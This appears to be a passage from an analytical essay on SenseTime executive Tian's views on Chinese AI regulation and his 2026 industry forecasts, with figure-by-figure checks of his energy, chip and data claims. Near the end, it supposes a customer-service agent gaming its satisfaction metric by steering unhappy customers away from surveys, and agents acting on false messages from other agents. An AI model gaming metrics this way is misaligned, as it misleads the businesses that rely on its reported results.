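Tian's public comments on these rules are scarce. At WAIC in July 2023 he had a smaller part than the year before. In the provisional agenda for its forum, SenseTime (2023) assigned the ethics talk to Zhang Wang, the chair of the ethics committee, and listed Tian as moderator of a 20-minute panel on "collaborative intelligence". The agenda does not include his remarks. He is not known to have discussed the interim measures in an interview or to have given a WAIC talk after 2023.

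He and Hu did represent SenseTime in the working group for the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), alongside people from Ant Group, Zhipu and a government research academy. The report came out in November, so Tian was still speaking for SenseTime late that year. It is poor evidence of what he personally wanted, because a group wrote it.

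His clearest requests are in the last chapter of *日日新，思无邪*, which he shares with Hu and the company. They ask governments to:

- set clear, workable minimum rules for risks that people have already observed, especially on privacy, intellectual property, monopoly and basic model safety;
- coordinate regulation across borders and lower the cost of complying with it;
- teach the public about generative AI, and strengthen the "guidance and supervision" of media and public opinion to stop false information.

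They also want companies and research institutions to invest more in safety tools. Their proposals include faster action on some harms, so they are not simply asking for lighter rules. But their call for more supervision of public opinion is an odd way to fight misinformation, because it gives more power to officials who may want to suppress accurate reports.

The interim measures match several of these requests. They cover privacy, intellectual property and monopoly, and encourage international cooperation. But the regulator had approved the text on 23 May, weeks before the white paper came out, so the white paper cannot have influenced it. SenseTime may have commented on the draft privately. The exemption for research and the removal of fines probably helped the company most, but neither is among its published requests.

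The labelling rules of 2025 come closest to the clear requirements that Tian and Hu wanted. Four departments issued them in March with a mandatory technical standard, and both took effect on 1 September. Huanqiu's *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025) explains that the rules divide the labelling work among services that generate content, platforms that distribute it and users who post it. SenseTime was well prepared, since it already labelled and watermarked its output in 2023. This labelling was not purely voluntary, because the synthetic-media rules of January 2023 already called for it.

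A general AI law has taken much longer. Tian and Hu noted in 2023 that the government planned to send a draft to the legislature that year. In June 2026 China was still preparing to write one, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026) by Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University. Sun argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead the law, which sounds like SenseTime's position. But Sun proposes asking whether a system's judgment is good enough for its abilities and the job it does, rather than starting from a list of observed harms. A capable system with poor judgment might be acceptable in a game but unacceptable in a hospital. This test could catch a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, which SenseTime's focus on observed risks would not do.

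### Interest and expertise

SenseTime has an obvious conflict of interest in giving this advice, because it sells generative AI and gains if regulators do what it recommends. The state also had reasons to be lenient. Zhang (2023) argues in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that the Chinese government was trying to strengthen the industry, despite its reputation for strict control. When a company and its regulator both want growth, few people in the discussion speak for those who are harmed.

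However, lighter rules are not always in SenseTime's interest. It benefits most from rules it is already equipped to meet. It sells watermarks and model tests, so some requirements create customers for it. As a large company, it can also afford an approval process that a small rival may struggle with.

The usual defence is that regulators need the knowledge of the people who build these systems. Yicai's editorial *如何监管AI？人类必须迈过一道坎* (2026) goes further, arguing that if developers cannot measure AI's unknown risks, outside regulators with less information can hardly do better, so regulation should begin with industry self-discipline. The premise is plausible, but it weakens the case for self-discipline, because developers who cannot measure a risk cannot promise to contain it. Regulators can also obtain much of the missing knowledge by demanding access, as Chinese officials do when they test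 a model without its filters.

SenseTime's expertise deserves weight on technical questions, such as whether a watermark survives cropping or how much a filter reduces a model's usefulness. It deserves less weight on which risks the law can leave for later, because the company has money at stake and has not published the test results others would need to check its judgment.

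## The 2026 outlook: industry policy, AGI and competition with the United States

Tian's article of 31 January 2026, *马斯克未来启示,“十五五”AI新趋势与新动能*, answers four questions from a large company. The title refers to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, and to the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2026–2030. China's legislature adopted the plan at its 2026 session, according to KPMG (2026), after Tian had published. Tian mentions the plan only in the title and names no Chinese company. Most of his examples come from Musk's businesses.

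### Computing power, energy and data

Tian sees three bottlenecks for AI and proposes remedies for each. He gives no sources for his figures.

| Bottleneck | Tian's figures | His remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Processor power grows about 60% a year but memory bandwidth only 10%, which leaves processors idle 60% of the time | Stacked chips, chips that calculate inside memory, and eventually data centres in space |
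| Energy | AI will use 10% of the world's electricity by 2030, and renewables can supply only 35% | Batteries on the grid, then solar satellites |
| Training data | Demand for good data grows 200% a year, but the supply of lawful, high-quality text grows 15% | Live data from social media, cars and brain implants |

The computing problem is real, because a processor can work only as fast as data reach it, a limit engineers call the memory wall. But Tian's figures fit badly with another of his forecasts, that AI chips will become very cheap. He writes that each generation of high-end chips costs 30% more to make, while the gain in performance has fallen from 40% to 15%. At those rates, a given amount of computing now costs about 13% more with each generation, so cheap chips would depend entirely on the new designs.

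Tian describes a gap of 13 to 1 between demand for data and supply, but this is the ratio of their growth rates (200% to 15%) rather than of the amounts. If demand and supply started equal and grew at his rates, demand would be about 18 times supply after three years. He also says Musk's social network X gets trillions of posts a day. Even one trillion would mean about 125 posts a day from every person on Earth.

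The remedy is more sensible than the numbers. SenseTime has also turned to models that combine text with images and video, and the South China Morning Post (2025) presented the company's V6 models as a response to the shortage of good text. Developers can also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which requires much less new writing.

Tian leaves out algorithms, though better ones could ease all three of his bottlenecks by getting more out of the same chips, electricity and data. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese AI company Zhipu, was asked to choose between computing power, data and algorithms, and answered that the main bottleneck changes over time.

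### How much electricity AI will use

Tian's 10% forecast looks far too high. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres would use about 945 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. KPMG's *AI的双重价值* (2026) gives a similar estimate, slightly more than Japan now uses. AI accounts for only part of this consumption, while Tian's 10% would be more than 3,000 billion kilowatt-hours. He may be including AI chips in phones, glasses and other devices, but these use little power.

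His number is closer to some forecasts for China alone. *人工智能发展下算力的电力需求测算方法研究*, a Chinese journal article, puts the electricity use of the country's data centres at 800 to 1,500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or roughly 6–12% of Chinese consumption if the total keeps growing by about 5% a year. The broker Soochow Securities (2026) puts computing's electricity use at 193.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, which was 1.9% of the national total and 17% more than the year before. Reaching even the lower forecast would take growth of about 33% a year, nearly twice that rate.

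Tian's figures for cooling also conflict. He writes that cooling takes 40% of a data centre's electricity, but he puts the ratio of its total electricity to the amount that reaches the computers at 1.4. At that ratio, everything except the computers takes only 29% of the total.

He is right that electricity needs attention from planners. The government's plan for AI in the energy sector covers uses such as predicting equipment faults and balancing renewable power. It does not cover how to supply the AI industry with electricity, according to the introduction to *Implementation Opinions*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

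Tian's short-term answer is batteries that charge when demand is low and discharge when it peaks. He expects them to double what the existing grid can deliver, which is possible only where power stations have a lot of spare off-peak capacity and the batteries run long enough to use it. China Youth Daily cites official figures showing that China's capacity in batteries and other new forms of storage grew about twentyfold between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. The average installation could run for only 2.3 hours, which is enough to move midday solar power into the evening but not to cover a cloudy week.

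Tian's long-term answer is to put solar panels and data centres in orbit. His claim that panels there produce 7–10 times as much electricity as on the ground is plausible, since sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere and some orbits have almost no night. Cooling would be harder than he suggests. Although space is cold, equipment in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. At 27°C, a surface radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 11 hectares of radiators, even if they radiated from both sides.

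Tian also expects the move to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold. But chips and other hardware make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and the operator would still have to buy them and then pay to launch them. Musk's case depends on launch prices falling to $100 per kilogram. Tian does not mention that Musk has a conflict of interest, since he sells the rockets and the batteries.

### China's electricity and American chips

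The article's only direct comparison between China and the United States also comes from Musk. Tian reports Musk's view that China can deploy 1,500 gigawatts of solar power a year, that its electricity output will reach three times that of the United States in 2026, and that this gives it a lead in the foundations of AI computing.

The direction is right, but the numbers are too high. Liao Hua and Wei Yiming (2026), energy researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, found that renewables grew far faster than expected between 2021 and 2025. However, China installed about 315 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, and the figure of 1,500 is closer to what its factories could make in a year. China used a little over 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, while the United States generated about 4.4 trillion. For China to reach three times the American level in 2026, its consumption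 would have had to grow by more than 25% in one year, compared with about 5% in 2025.

AI needs chips as well as electricity. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expects the gap to widen. He attributes much of the gap to US and allied export controls, and adds that China struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers.

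By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the controls left a gap in the market that Huawei and Chinese start-ups filled with products that work well enough, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Huang wants to sell in China again, so he has a reason to stress the controls' drawbacks. But the two accounts are compatible, because export controls can hold back China's computing power now and still give its chipmakers the customers they need to improve.

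Cheap electricity helps China compensate for weaker chips, because a company can link more of them together and pay for the extra power. Graylin and colleagues describe a Huawei system that links up to 8,192 processors. Soochow Securities also lists industrial electricity prices and the move of data centres to western China among the reasons Chinese models are cheap to run. Cheap power helps much less if a company cannot get enough chips.

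Tian's article doesn't mention export controls, although they directly affect his first bottleneck, the shortage of computing power. He attributes the shortage to physics and manufacturing costs, which are not specific to China. The 2021 SenseTime report he co-wrote was more specific about China. It gave examples of adapting software to Chinese chips and called for independent control of core technology.

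State media also put more weight on independence. CGTN (2025), China's international broadcaster, named domestic computing power, national data resources and open-source development as the main AI trends for 2026–2030. Tian shares the interest in computing and data but does not discuss open models, which other companies can download and adapt. He expects doctors and engineers to adapt small models with their own data on cloud platforms. His plans do not require open models, because a cloud company could offer that service while keeping its main model closed.

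### Video and software in 2030

Tian forecasts that AI will make 70% of the video on the internet by 2030. He argues mainly from cost, writing that in 2025 AI already made product videos for online shops at less than a hundredth of the usual price and brand advertising at less than a thirtieth. Low costs make it likely that AI will produce a very large share of new uploads, but they are much weaker evidence of what people will watch. Tian does not specify whether he means the number of videos or viewing time, and his forecast could be right for one and badly wrong for the other.

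Tian predicts that AI will meet 80% of software development needs by itself. Users will describe what they want in ordinary language, and AI will write, test and release the program. His description of current tools as mainly completing code was already out of date, because by January 2026 AI agents could write and test changes across a whole project.

Progress since then makes the forecast look reasonable, and perhaps cautious. By late 2026, AI agents could handle much longer programming tasks than a year before. But Tian also expects AI to work without a developer to steer it or check the result. He does not define "development needs", so the 80% figure will be hard to verify.

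Tian expects sales of AI coding tools to rise from $6.21 billion in 2024 to nearly $100 billion in 2030, which is growth of about 59% a year. Such fast growth is less surprising in a market that had barely started than it would be in an established one.

### AI+, AGI and the role of the state

In 2023, Tian and Hu Zhengkun described a shift to general models that people in Chinese industry call AI 2.0. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, had made a similar point at WAIC in July 2021, when he spoke of an era defined by the "universal model". In his 2026 article, Tian predicts that customers will stop choosing models at all. He expects them to give a cloud platform a goal, such as lower supply-chain costs, and the platform to assemble the agents to reach it.

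Although the article is about Musk's view of the future, Tian does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. He takes up Musk's ideas about batteries and satellites but leaves out the prediction Musk had made at Davos nine days earlier, that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of the year.

AI+, the policy of spreading AI through all industries, is closer to Tian's interests. It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to *“人工智能+”赋能新质生产力发展内在机理与路径探索*, an article in a Beihang University journal. CCTV's *人工智能催生更多从“0到1”新发现* describes a crane factory in Xuzhou where switching a production line to another model used to take two or three people five or six hours and now takes ten minutes. CCTV is a state broadcaster, so it has reason to pick a successful example.

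The subtitle of Tian's book 《AI商业进化论》, roughly *The Evolution of AI Business*, includes "AI+" and "new quality productive forces", the Chinese leadership's term for growth through advanced technology. The publisher advertises "four laws" of AI development and case studies from business. Tian also makes a forecast that resembles government policy. He expects 90% of connected devices in leading countries to contain AI chips and agents by 2030, and the government's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of smart devices and agents by the same year. The match could be a coincidence, but if Tian relied on the Chinese target, it is a weak basis for a forecast about several countries.

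Tian asks nothing of the state in the article. He leaves chips, batteries and satellites to companies, and advises each business to begin by joining all its data into one working model of its customers, orders and assets, following the example of the American software company Palantir. His requests to government date from 2023 and mostly concern regulation. China's planners want the state to play a larger role. CGTN describes a national effort to mobilise resources for AI and make the country more self-reliant.

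### Risks missing from the outlook

The article's only safety concern is data privacy, which Tian mentions once, in connection with trading small models. By contrast, his 2023 white paper included a list of risks, among them lost jobs. The 2026 article describes robots replacing manual workers, who move on to more creative work, but Tian does not consider workers who cannot make that change.

Several of his forecasts raise problems that his earlier principles should have covered. He wants agents to reorder stock across company boundaries without waiting for a person, and welcomes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had just become popular, as an early sign of a network of such agents. But an agent could place orders based on a false message from another agent. He also expects companies to pay for customer-service agents according to how much customer satisfaction rises, but an agent could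 raise the score by steering unhappy customers away from the survey.

He also reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, can repeatedly improve the design of AI chips. People who worry about losing control of AI pay close attention to systems that help build their successors, but Tian treats this ability purely as progress. Musk signed the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training that Tian and Hu cited.

This is partly because Tian was now writing for companies that wanted commercial advice about trends, not for an ethics committee. But a business about to give agents access to its orders and customer data needs to know how those agents can fail.

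### Tech4SDG

Tian did practical work on international cooperation as secretary-general of Tech4SDG, the Asian alliance for the UN's development goals. James Ong, founder of the Singapore-based AI institute that helped start the alliance, was a co-founder of Tech4SDG and its secretary-general for Singapore, according to SingCham Shanghai.

The idea goes back to 2020, when SenseTime called for an alliance on sustainable AI. Tian promoted a similar plan in *SenseTime Practice*, a set of slides on a UN website that he signed as "Ben Tian". The slides are undated but describe preparations for the Beijing Winter Olympics of 2022. They match SenseTime projects to the UN goals, with mixed results:

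- **A good fit:** image recognition that helps ships avoid collisions, satellite images for studying water and weather, and AI courses in 35 high schools in Jinzhong, a city in Shanxi province.
- **A poor fit:** an art exhibition under health, and face-recognition standards under sustainable cities.
- **No clear link:** a regional headquarters in Chengdu under ending poverty. Its business extended to Xinjiang, the region at the centre of the US sanctions.

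None of the entries measures progress towards a goal. The slides also contain demands on governments, including carbon pricing and an end to fossil-fuel subsidies, but these draw on a UN report, so they are weak evidence of Tian's own political views.

In October 2022 the alliance and SenseTime released a white paper in Singapore on the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. Tian's institute published the paper. SenseTime (2022) illustrated the launch with its own products, including a digital shop assistant in Guangzhou and augmented-reality tours in Riyadh, and did not connect them to any particular UN goal.

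The white paper relied on a forecast by the consultancy Analysis Group that the metaverse would add $3 trillion to the world economy within ten years, a third of it in the Asia-Pacific region. Meta, which had renamed itself after the metaverse, paid for the study. The consultants assumed that the metaverse would spread as mobile phones had, but SenseTime left this assumption out of its summary.
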